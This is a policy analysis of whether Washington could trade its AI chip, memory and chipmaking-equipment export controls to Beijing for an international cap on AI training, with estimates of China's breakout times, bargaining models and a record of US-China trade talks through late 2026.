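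Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, though customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

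If China hid the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents under a cap and used them all in a single run, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 50 days. The run would take 114 days at the low end of the estimate's interval and 21 at the high end. In practice the chips are scattered among many buyers, and a run using a tenth of the median would take about 500 days. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so Beijing has had little reason to keep track of who owns them. It would struggle to give inspectors a full list even if it meant to comply.

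Lifting the chip controls would help with this problem. A licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer, and a company that can buy legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the illegal trade recovered. The benefit can also fail to appear if Beijing lets in few chips. It let in so few H200s that, by late October 2026, an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources.

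Legal sales would therefore offset the growth in China's stock only if they made it much easier to count. If the sales doubled the stock, inspectors would have to halve the share that is hidden to keep the breakout time the same.

### High-bandwidth memory

If Washington lifted only the memory controls, Huawei could buy high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits its output. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. Huawei would still have to attach the memory to processors and test the result, so the first extra chips might appear within a few months and large numbers perhaps within a year.

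Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper limit. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's compute output, which matches Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by then without foreign memory.

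If Huawei could buy as much memory as Nvidia in 2028, only the nine-to-one gap would remain, and its output could reach about 11% of Nvidia's. With equal memory in 2026, the limit would be more than a third. Both limits are generous because they assume that Huawei could get enough processors to go with the memory. The world added roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If Nvidia alone made that many in 2028, which is probably too low an estimate, Huawei could produce about 1.1 million that year with foreign memory and 100,000 without it.

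After a violation, Washington could stop deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Huawei could keep using what it had already stockpiled or built into chips. Chinese companies have prepared for a cut-off before. Reuters reported in August 2024, four months before the HBM controls, that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling memory from Samsung. An agreement that allowed HBM sales would need a limit on purchases, or Huawei could buy several years' supply before Beijing broke the cap.

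The memory controls are also the ones whose decline in importance is easiest to date. On these estimates, Chinese factories will have closed most of the memory gap without foreign help by 2028, and Huawei's slow processors will limit its output more than any shortage of memory. Washington would then be offering China less by lifting the memory controls, and would also be giving up less itself.

### Chipmaking equipment

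Lifting the controls on equipment would help China the most in the long run but hardly at all at first. With EUV machines, SMIC could print finer circuits and narrow the nine-to-one gap directly. Huawei's alternative is to stack layers of circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but according to Epoch AI the first Ascend chip to use it will not arrive until 2030.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona is the best public guide to how long a new factory takes. TSMC, the world's most experienced contract chipmaker, began building it in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. SMIC has never made chips in volume with EUV and would have to learn the technique as well as install the machines, so four or five years seems a reasonable guess. Older machines for its existing factories would help sooner, perhaps within a year or two, because its engineers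 already know how to use them.

Washington would keep some power over chipmaking machines after delivery, but it would need the Dutch government's help with EUV machines and the Japanese government's help with Japanese tools. EUV machines need constant maintenance by ASML's engineers, and parts such as the mirror that collects the light wear out. In principle, the Netherlands could make the machines useless by ordering ASML to stop servicing them.

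One partial trial suggests that withdrawing service has less effect on older equipment. In October 2022, American toolmakers including Lam Research and KLA pulled their staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of flash memory, to comply with the new rules. The company kept producing and has since expanded, partly with Chinese tools. Its machines were less demanding than EUV, and Chinese engineers had more practice with them. The West could therefore plausibly stop Chinese factories from running EUV machines by withdrawing service, but it is doubtful that it could do the same with the older machines that produce most of China's AI chips today.

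Even a successful cut-off of service would work slowly. A factory with a store of spare parts could run for months, and a breakout would use chips that already exist. The cut-off would not slow a 22-day open run and might slow a 441-day secret one only slightly. It would matter more in the race that followed, by reducing the number of chips China could add in the next few years.

Because of these delays, Washington would also give up little at first by promising to lift the equipment controls. For the first few years China would have machines, buildings and trainees but few additional chips. If China violated the agreement during that time, Washington could stop deliveries before they had raised China's breakout capacity much. Once the factories were running, China would have a source of chips that no American sales ban could shut down.

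### Whether the controls lose their effect

Many critics argue that the controls push China to do without American technology. Nvidia held about 90% of China's market for AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Nvidia's share has since dropped below 60% and that Chinese chipmakers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls correlate with faster chip production in China and argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency gains in Chinese models. If this continues, the controls will become less useful each year, both as protection and as something to trade.

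China's domestic chips have made the most progress in inference, where real competition has emerged, but they still fall short for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Some Chinese companies nevertheless claim to have trained large models on them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines several of these claims, including one by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan's claim is true, China could break out from the cap using only its own chips.

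The correlation does not show how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry long before 2022. It also refused most H200 imports when they were legal and told companies to run their models on domestic processors, which suggests that it would go on protecting the industry if Washington relaxed the controls. Lifting the chip controls would therefore probably not restore Nvidia's old market share, and keeping them may add less to China's effort to build its own chips than critics suppose.

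The opposing view, which Chinese companies themselves express, is that they still cannot get enough good chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Lau's remark is weaker evidence than Liang's because he was talking about one rule and did not rank chips against other problems, though Liang's is two years old.

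Companies' behavior is better evidence. CNAS found that of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, only two used Chinese chips for training. The Indian Express describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The tripled price of H200 servers also suggests that Chinese companies still want US chips.

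Both sides can be right, because China's output of AI chips is growing even as it falls further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and forecasts that this share will fall to about 1% in 2028. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The right measure depends on what the controls are meant to do under a cap. China's own stock of compute matters most for a secret breakout, and if that stock doubled every year without any legal imports, the controls would gain less time each year. In the race after an open breakout, the ratio between the two countries' stocks matters more, and Epoch AI's forecast implies that the controls will be more useful in 2028 than they are today.

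### Trading now or later

If the controls are losing their effect, Washington should trade them early, while Beijing would still give something for them. If they are holding, Washington can wait until inspections have worked for a few years before giving anything up. The evidence suggests that the controls are losing their effect at some layers and holding at others.

The argument for an early trade is strongest for the memory controls, because Chinese factories will probably weaken their effect by 2028 anyway. Trading them early is also riskier, since the same estimates imply that foreign memory would help Huawei more in 2026, when its processors are closer to Nvidia's in compute per gigabyte. Limiting the amount of memory sold each year would reduce that risk.

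The case for waiting to lift controls is stronger for equipment. Nvidia's growing lead in compute per gigabyte depends partly on keeping EUV machines from SMIC, and no Chinese substitute is close. As a compromise, the United States could promise equipment early and deliver it slowly, which would give Beijing a reason to comply in the years before the machines produced any chips.

Finished chips are the worst thing to hand over early, because they raise breakout capacity fastest and Washington cannot retrieve them. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it would concede little in exchange for older chips. It might concede more for Blackwell chips, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has already suggested the United States could sell those to China in two or three years. Beijing has little reason to accept limits on its AI programme in exchange for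 chips it expects to be able to buy anyway.

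## Why China might accept a cap with the controls in place, and why it might refuse

Beijing might accept a cap even if it received no chips in return. China faces the controls with or without an agreement, but an agreement would limit an otherwise unlimited race against a rival with far more compute. The controls alone therefore do not make refusal rational. Beijing has a reason to refuse only if the cap would harm it more than help it, if the controls would do more damage under a cap than without one, or if it expects a better offer.

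### What China would gain

A cap would restrain American companies first, because they own most of the chips that could exceed it. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, an American company working with the US government develops an AI system that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build AI far beyond human level, and it threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Inspectors mostly watch the United States, since China has too little compute to need much monitoring, and China may also get older American models or a share of the economic gains. China's shortage of chips, which the controls help to cause, works in its favour in this scenario, but the United States agrees to the deal only under threat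 of war.

Chinese officials also describe AI as dangerous. In September 2026 the minister of state security wrote that it posed six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Beijing still rejected American calls for a slowdown. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These risks give Beijing a motive for some limit, though perhaps a narrower one than a cap on all large training runs.

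*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a rough calculation of how much risk of catastrophe would deter both sides from breaking an agreement. Suppose each side values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. Breaking it is then worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times the present balance if no catastrophe happens. The paper concludes that a chance of catastrophe of about 10% would be enough to keep both sides in the agreement, and the calculation gives 11%.

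By the same calculation, if China's chance of winning were 25%, racing would be worth only 0.375 times the present balance, even if the race carried no danger. A weaker country therefore has more reason than a stronger one to accept an agreement that preserves the balance. The calculation assumes that losing is worth nothing, that the agreement works, and that China is content with its present position, though few people in Beijing would agree with the last assumption.

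A cap would also save money. In Gan's model of a paused race, each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both comply than if both race. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. If China expected to win only a quarter of the strategic control in a race, instead of the half that Gan assumes, its gain would fall to 1.2, and half of that would be saved costs. In this model, the follower spends as much on racing as the leader but has a smaller chance of winning strategic control.

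### What China would risk

The most serious objection for China is that the United States could finish a secret training run in about a seventh of the time China would need, so Beijing would have to trust inspectors far more than Washington would. But the United States has the same advantage without an agreement, and can use it openly. The risk is a reason to refuse only if a US breakout from the cap would be worse for China than the race it would otherwise be in.

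In Gan's payoffs, a country that complies with a cap while its rival secretly advances gets 0.6. A country that expects a quarter of the strategic control gets only 0.4 from an open race, because it pays for the race and shares the greater danger of two programmes. If China expects that share, it would lose nothing by signing, even if it were certain that Washington would cheat. This odd result comes from Gan's assumption that a country that loses control keeps everything else it values. Chinese leaders who think a decisive American AI system would threaten the Communist Party's rule would give being cheated a much lower payoff, perhaps a negative one.

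A cap could also make China's position worse in ways the model leaves out. If the United States broke the cap, China might have stopped its own largest projects and would have to restart them while the Americans were already training. Inspectors would have learned where China's data centres are, which could help an enemy attack or sabotage them. And while Beijing believed that Washington was complying, it would hold back other responses, such as restricting rare earths. These disadvantages grow with how much the cap changes China's behaviour. If the limit is far above anything China could train, China gives up very little by signing, beyond accepting inspections.

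The second objection is that China would be agreeing to a cap it lacks the chips to reach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states that followed an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, so access to chips would be the reward for accepting oversight. Under a cap that left the export controls in place, China would accept oversight without gaining that access. Chinese officials could reasonably complain that the United States was using arms control to make permanent a shortage it had caused.

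Beijing may also expect the controls to become less effective. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at its AI governance centre write that Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. They cite a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a public ranking of models, in March 2026. They conclude that export controls are not a long-term solution for the United States. If Beijing believed this, it would expect a stronger negotiating position in a few years and would be reluctant to fix limits now.

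The 41% figure is weaker support for waiting than it appears, because it measures the Chinese share of China's own market, which rises whenever Beijing keeps American chips out, even if that leaves the country with less compute overall. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 is evidence against waiting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also argues that a country that lets the leader carry on may fall so far behind in technology and wealth that it has little left to bargain with, so it would do better to press for limits while its military and economic power still gives it leverage.

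Some people in Beijing may want the controls to stay. *GPS-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models played 13 governments, companies and other parties affected by the 2022 chip controls. Most chose to adjust the controls, but the model playing the Chinese government chose to keep them as a mandate for self-reliance. None of the 77 coalitions included players from both the American and Chinese sides. The simulation used two Chinese language models that knew the public record, so it shows how they interpret that record and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want. The Chinese player's choice is consistent, though, with Beijing's refusal to import most of the H200s it could have had.

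Domestic standing is harder to quantify. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that companies could do this without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", and he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry answered that Washington was seeking "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

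The ministry was reacting to an essay by a company executive, who had nothing to offer China. An American president who offered inspected limits on American companies might get a different answer. But Beijing would still have to explain to its public why it had signed an agreement that left the controls in place. The Fudan researchers write that Beijing could see accepting Washington's conditions on the H200 as recognising American authority over the rules of the supply chain. Governments have signed visibly unequal limits before, as Japan did over battleships in 1922, but this has usually caused anger at home.

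### How the answer depends on the form of the cap

With the controls in place, China could most easily accept a cap on training runs. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it could reach the limit in about seven months with a tenth of its assumed stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so it could train models as large as any American one. Research methods would keep improving, however, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a country with more compute could run more AI research assistants and so find better methods faster without exceeding the limit. The United States would keep all 10.7 million of its H100-equivalents, and China would be as exposed to a breakout as before.

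A cap on total chips would reduce that exposure but would make the complaint about access much stronger. With a limit of five million H100-equivalents each, the American advantage would shrink from about seven to one to 3.3 to one without China buying any chips. China could then add 3.5 million, mostly from its own factories. On the rough estimate given earlier, Huawei could make about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 without foreign memory and about 1.1 million with it. At those rates, adding 3.5 million would take 35 years without foreign memory and a little over three years with it. Other Chinese chipmakers and licensed imports would shorten the 35 years, but hardly enough for China to see the limit as equal in practice. If Beijing wanted one concession under this form of cap, access to foreign memory would be a sensible choice.

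China's forecast matters most under a cap on growth. An equal percentage limit would hold the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about seven to one. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would reject this as permanent inferiority, but one that expected to fall further behind might welcome it. Without a cap, if the American stock tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, while China's doubled, the ratio would grow to almost eleven to one.

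Gao's suggestion would in effect limit what AI systems can do instead of the compute behind them. China might find this the easiest kind of limit to accept in public, since it would not mention chips and would apply to everyone's systems alike. But it would protect China least. Inspectors would need tests that developers could not cheat, which nobody has built yet. The country with more compute could also still run its permitted systems at a much larger scale.

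### A bargaining example

This invented example shows how these considerations could combine. Suppose the cap is worth 6 to the United States and 2 to China, and exposure to a faster American breakout subtracts 3 from China's total. Lifting the chip controls adds 3 to China's total and subtracts 2 from the American total. Lifting the equipment controls adds 5 to China's total and subtracts 7 from the American total. Each government gets zero without a deal, so it signs if its total is above zero.

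| What Washington lifts | China's total | America's total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 − 3 = −1 | 6 | China refuses |
| Chip controls | 2 − 3 + 3 = +2 | 6 − 2 = +4 | Both sign |
| Equipment controls | 2 − 3 + 5 = +4 | 6 − 7 = −1 | Washington refuses |
| Both | 2 − 3 + 3 + 5 = +7 | 6 − 2 − 7 = −3 | Washington refuses |

The American loss from lifting equipment controls is set high because Washington could not shut down Chinese factories once they were running, at least if they used older machines. Some Americans would put the losses from lifting chip and equipment controls higher. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise attributes part of the democracies'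 lead in compute to export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in this view, though many officials with no such interest share it. If the United States lost more than 6 by lifting the chip controls, Washington would refuse that deal as well.

Chip controls are the better thing to trade in this example because China gains 3 for every 2 that the United States gives up, compared with 5 for every 7 with equipment controls. This would hold even if the two governments could compensate each other in other ways, such as a longer guarantee of rare-earth supplies. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the present truce, under which Beijing keeps rare earths flowing in return for lower tariffs. China could offer enough rare earths to make Washington accept the equipment deal, but both could do better by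 lifting the chip controls and sharing the larger total gain.

Suppose China expects the chip controls to fade anyway, so removing them is worth only 0.5 to it. A deal that lifts only the chip controls then leaves China at −0.5, and it refuses. Washington would do better to keep the chip controls and offer to lift part of the equipment controls, such as those on servicing older machines. If China's gain and the US loss are both proportional to the share lifted, lifting slightly more than a fifth would be enough for China to accept, and the United States would lose about 1.4 from lifting them.

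This variation is somewhat inconsistent, though. If the controls were about to fade, China would soon have more compute and would fear an American breakout less. If its exposure cost then fell from 3 to below 2, it would sign without any concession. A low value for chips combined with a high exposure cost makes more sense if Beijing distrusts American chips than if it expects to do without them soon. The Fudan researchers give this some support, saying that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or insecure.

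If inspectors instead monitored American data centres closely enough to halve China's exposure, from 3 to 1.5, China's total would become +0.5 and it would sign with every control in place. Washington would prefer this to lifting the chip controls if its loss from the additional monitoring were less than 2. A loss that small is doubtful, because inspectors would have to find American breakouts much faster than Chinese ones.

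The United States might recover part of that cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American restraint would benefit the United States, in answer to the objection that it is an undue concession to adversaries. A rival that feared an overwhelming American advantage might start a war to prevent it, and such a war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. On this argument, Washington should value inspections that calm Beijing for their own sake.

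### A bargaining position or a true minimum

Beijing has asked for looser chip controls in trade talks, but nobody has yet offered it a cap. If it responded to such an offer by demanding that Washington lift the chip controls, Washington could not tell from the demand whether China would refuse the cap otherwise. Suppose exposure lowers China's payoff by only 1 instead of 3. China would then gain 1 from a cap with all the controls in place, but it would gain 4 if Washington also lifted the chip controls. China would therefore make the same demand whether exposure lowered its payoff by 1 or by 3.

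Washington would have to guess whether China's demand to lift the chip controls is a bluff. If it refuses, it gets 6 if China is bluffing and nothing if China means it. If it lifts the controls, it gets 4 in either case. Lifting them is the better choice once Washington thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China means it, since 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4. Washington can therefore do better by conceding even when the demand is probably a bluff. Beijing can work this out too, which gives it a reason to demand removal whether or not it needs it.

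China also has a reason to ask for more than the removal of the chip controls. Washington would still gain 4 from the deal after lifting them, and could in theory give up more than half of the equipment controls as well before it preferred no agreement. China might get some of the equipment controls lifted by first demanding the removal of every control, which Washington would have to refuse. Washington could refuse at first and concede later, but American and Chinese companies would keep racing in the meantime, and China would learn that waiting brings concessions.

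The most useful way to test China's objection to the controls is to offer a substitute that meets it, because China's response would be more informative than its demands. If China fears a secret American breakout, it should be willing to drop its demand that the controls be removed in return for better access to inspect American data centres, or a cut in the American chip stock. If it refused every such offer without explaining why the offers fell short, it would probably be holding out for larger concessions or defending its standing at home.

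The order of China's requests would also help show what it wants most. Finished chips would shorten its breakout time within months, so a government afraid of falling behind during the agreement should want them first. One that mainly wanted an independent chip industry would ask for chipmaking equipment first and accept years of delay. The Fudan researchers expect the two governments to hold phased, technical consultations rather than relax all the controls at once. If Beijing accepts phasing, immediate removal of the controls is not its minimum demand.

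China's chip purchases already offer some evidence of whether it needs American chips to accept a cap. If Beijing says it cannot sign without them but keeps out those Washington has licensed, it probably does not need them to sign. Its treatment of the H200 fits this pattern, but the American conditions on the sales may explain it. The Fudan researchers mention the payment to the US government and the testing in the United States, which they say increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Offering the same chips without those conditions would be a clearer test.

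China may also be creating restrictions that it could trade away. In October 2026 its ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restrictions could cover AI models with two trillion parameters or more. If Beijing offered to drop them in return for the removal of American ones, that would be ordinary bargaining and would suggest that its demands are negotiable. But the draft may have nothing to do with a future cap. National security was one of the stated reasons for it, and an analyst quoted by KSL read it as a response to Western rules on sovereignty over technology.

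Preparation for inspections would be the most convincing evidence that China intends to sign an agreement, because it costs money and is of little use as a bluff. Beijing would have to find out who owns the smuggled chips, for example, and decide which ministry would deal with foreign inspectors. There is no public sign that these preparations have begun. The incident-notification channel that the two countries announced in September is a much smaller commitment, and Free Press Journal describes its status in December as unclear. The US treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on it at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, which suggests as little urgency in Washington as in Beijing.

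## What China has asked for when chip controls were on the table

The best evidence of what Beijing would want in return for a cap comes from trade talks. Between May 2025 and November 2026 the two governments repeatedly exchanged export restrictions, usually American ones on technology for Chinese ones on minerals. The talks are an imperfect guide, because governments publish only part of what they ask for and because China could win a concession on chips in a trade deal without accepting any limit on its AI programme.

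### Geneva and London, 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. It did so in response to President Trump's new tariffs, not the chip controls. In Geneva in May the two sides paused most of their retaliatory tariffs for 90 days, but their joint statement did not mention export controls.

Washington then added several new export restrictions, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US And China Agree To "Framework" Addressing Export Control Issues* (2025) lists. BIS warned that any use of Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export rules. It required licences for sales of chip-design software to China and stopped approving exports of jet engines to Chinese aircraft makers. Washington also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for China's petrochemical industry.

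In June, negotiators in London agreed on an exchange. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States would "take down our countermeasures" if China lifted its restrictions on rare earths. By 3 July Washington had removed its restrictions on software, engines and ethane. That month it also let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China, which it had stopped in April, and Lutnick linked this decision to the rare-earths deal.

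The warning about Ascend chips stayed in place. The published terms did not mention the chip, memory and equipment controls of 2022 to 2024, and the law firm saw no sign that the deal covered any American control older than April 2025. China therefore regained access to most of what it could buy in March, in exchange for releasing minerals it had withheld since April.

### The request on memory, August 2025

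China made its most specific request a few weeks later, shortly before a 12 August deadline for a trade deal. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025), which draws partly on that report, describes China's complaint that the controls make it harder for Chinese firms to produce AI chips. One insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", which fits the earlier estimate that foreign memory would multiply Huawei's possible output.

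China did not get the memory it had asked for, which would have helped Huawei, and it is not known to have offered anything specific in return. Washington relaxed its rules on finished chips instead, and Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20, a finished chip that would compete with Huawei.

The Financial Times report that Beijing asked for memory is the best single piece of evidence on China's priorities, but it is thin. The report relied on unnamed people, and Beijing may have asked for memory only because the H20 was already on offer. China's refusal of a weak chip also does not show how it would respond to an offer of Nvidia's best chips.

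### The Busan truce, October 2025

The next exchange also began with new restrictions. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Without the rule, an unlisted subsidiary can often buy goods that its listed parent cannot. In October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

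Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side then suspended its new measures until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Both countries also paused port fees on each other's ships. China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, according to a White House fact sheet reported by Fortune (2025).

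In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. After Busan, it also suspended this ban for a year, although the chip controls stayed in force. Beijing was evidently willing to pause its retaliation in return for something other than the removal of those controls.

The White House claimed more than this, saying in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But China's April 2025 licensing system continued. By May 2026 the White House had tacitly accepted that China's controls would stay, according to Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win*.

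China made no published concession in return when Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, so the largest relaxation of the controls on finished chips happened outside the bargaining.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and the head of Nvidia joined his delegation at the last minute. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Beijing itself was keeping Nvidia's H200 chip out of China at the time, and could have let it in without a summit.

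China made promises on minerals to Washington in May, though the two governments again described them differently. The White House said China would address American shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) found no mention of a rare-earth deal in Beijing's statements. Neither government has published any concession on chips that China received in return.

Negotiators met again in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's visit to the White House. China's commerce ministry published ten outcomes, which Xinhua's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) reproduces. They include tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, new councils on trade and investment, easier access for American coal, and an AI dialogue. None of them concerns chips, memory or chipmaking equipment. The negotiators extended the truce by only two months, to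 10 January 2027, which the ministry said would give both sides time to assess how well they had carried out the truce's terms.

Chinese scholars mostly praised this result. Wang Yong of Peking University told the Global Times that the talks had moved from a truce meant to "stop the bleeding" to limited tariff cuts and institution-building. The same article, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, cites observers who list export controls, advanced chips and rare earths among the "structural tensions" the two sides still have to address. These scholars appear to see the chip controls as a lasting feature of the relationship, which might explain why Chinese negotiators have spent little effort on them in public.

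### Shenzhen, November 2026

The truce was tested in the weeks around the third summit of the year. On 6 November Greer and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that Beijing must immediately supply the rare earths and make the farm purchases it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Three days later China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls. It also continued to suspend its ban on selling goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The United States extended its stay of the Affiliates Rule to the same date in January.

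On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, Washington announced the rule restricting large-scale renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry responded that the United States had "abused export controls" and departed from what the two leaders had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

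The summit did not settle the dispute. In the Chinese account, the leaders promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Xi came closest to addressing the new rule when he said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once, which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* interprets as a veiled reference to it. The leaders did not announce a starting date for the September tariff cuts. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

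China therefore received no concession on the rule it had protested, but it kept the truce going. On 24 November it added two months to the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In early December 2026, these were the main restrictions.

| Restriction | Imposed by | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | United States | 2022–2024 | In force, with case-by-case review for the H200 class |
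| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | In force |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | September 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Wider controls on rare earths, diamonds and batteries | China | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | United States | November 2026 | In force |

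Although China has suspended its 2024 ban on critical mineral exports, general licensing requirements still apply to the minerals it covered, and a separate prohibition on exports for American military use remains, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, VOA, 2026).

### Minerals as a counter-threat

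Chinese producers supply 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials and rare earths in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. American factories cannot quickly replace Chinese suppliers, just as Chinese laboratories cannot quickly replace Nvidia. Beijing can therefore answer American restrictions with its own, and the newspaper says this leverage helped make Washington back down in 2025.

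Exporters of the seven rare earths still need a general licence or permission for each sale, so Chinese officials can slow deliveries without formally ending any suspension. American officials complained of shortfalls in September, November and December 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington licensed the H200 chip for sale, but Beijing then kept it out. A promise to lift restrictions therefore means little to either side unless it specifies quantities and delivery dates. If China agreed to a cap in return for chips, it would want such a schedule for the chips, and the United States would want one for minerals.

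The short suspensions are also a threat, because the restriction returns when a suspension ends unless the government extends it. Beijing could have retaliated in November by letting the gallium suspension lapse, without announcing anything new. Crowell & Moring point out that BIS can likewise bring back the Affiliates Rule without further notice. Each government can easily agree to such an exchange because it gives up very little and can recover it in a day.

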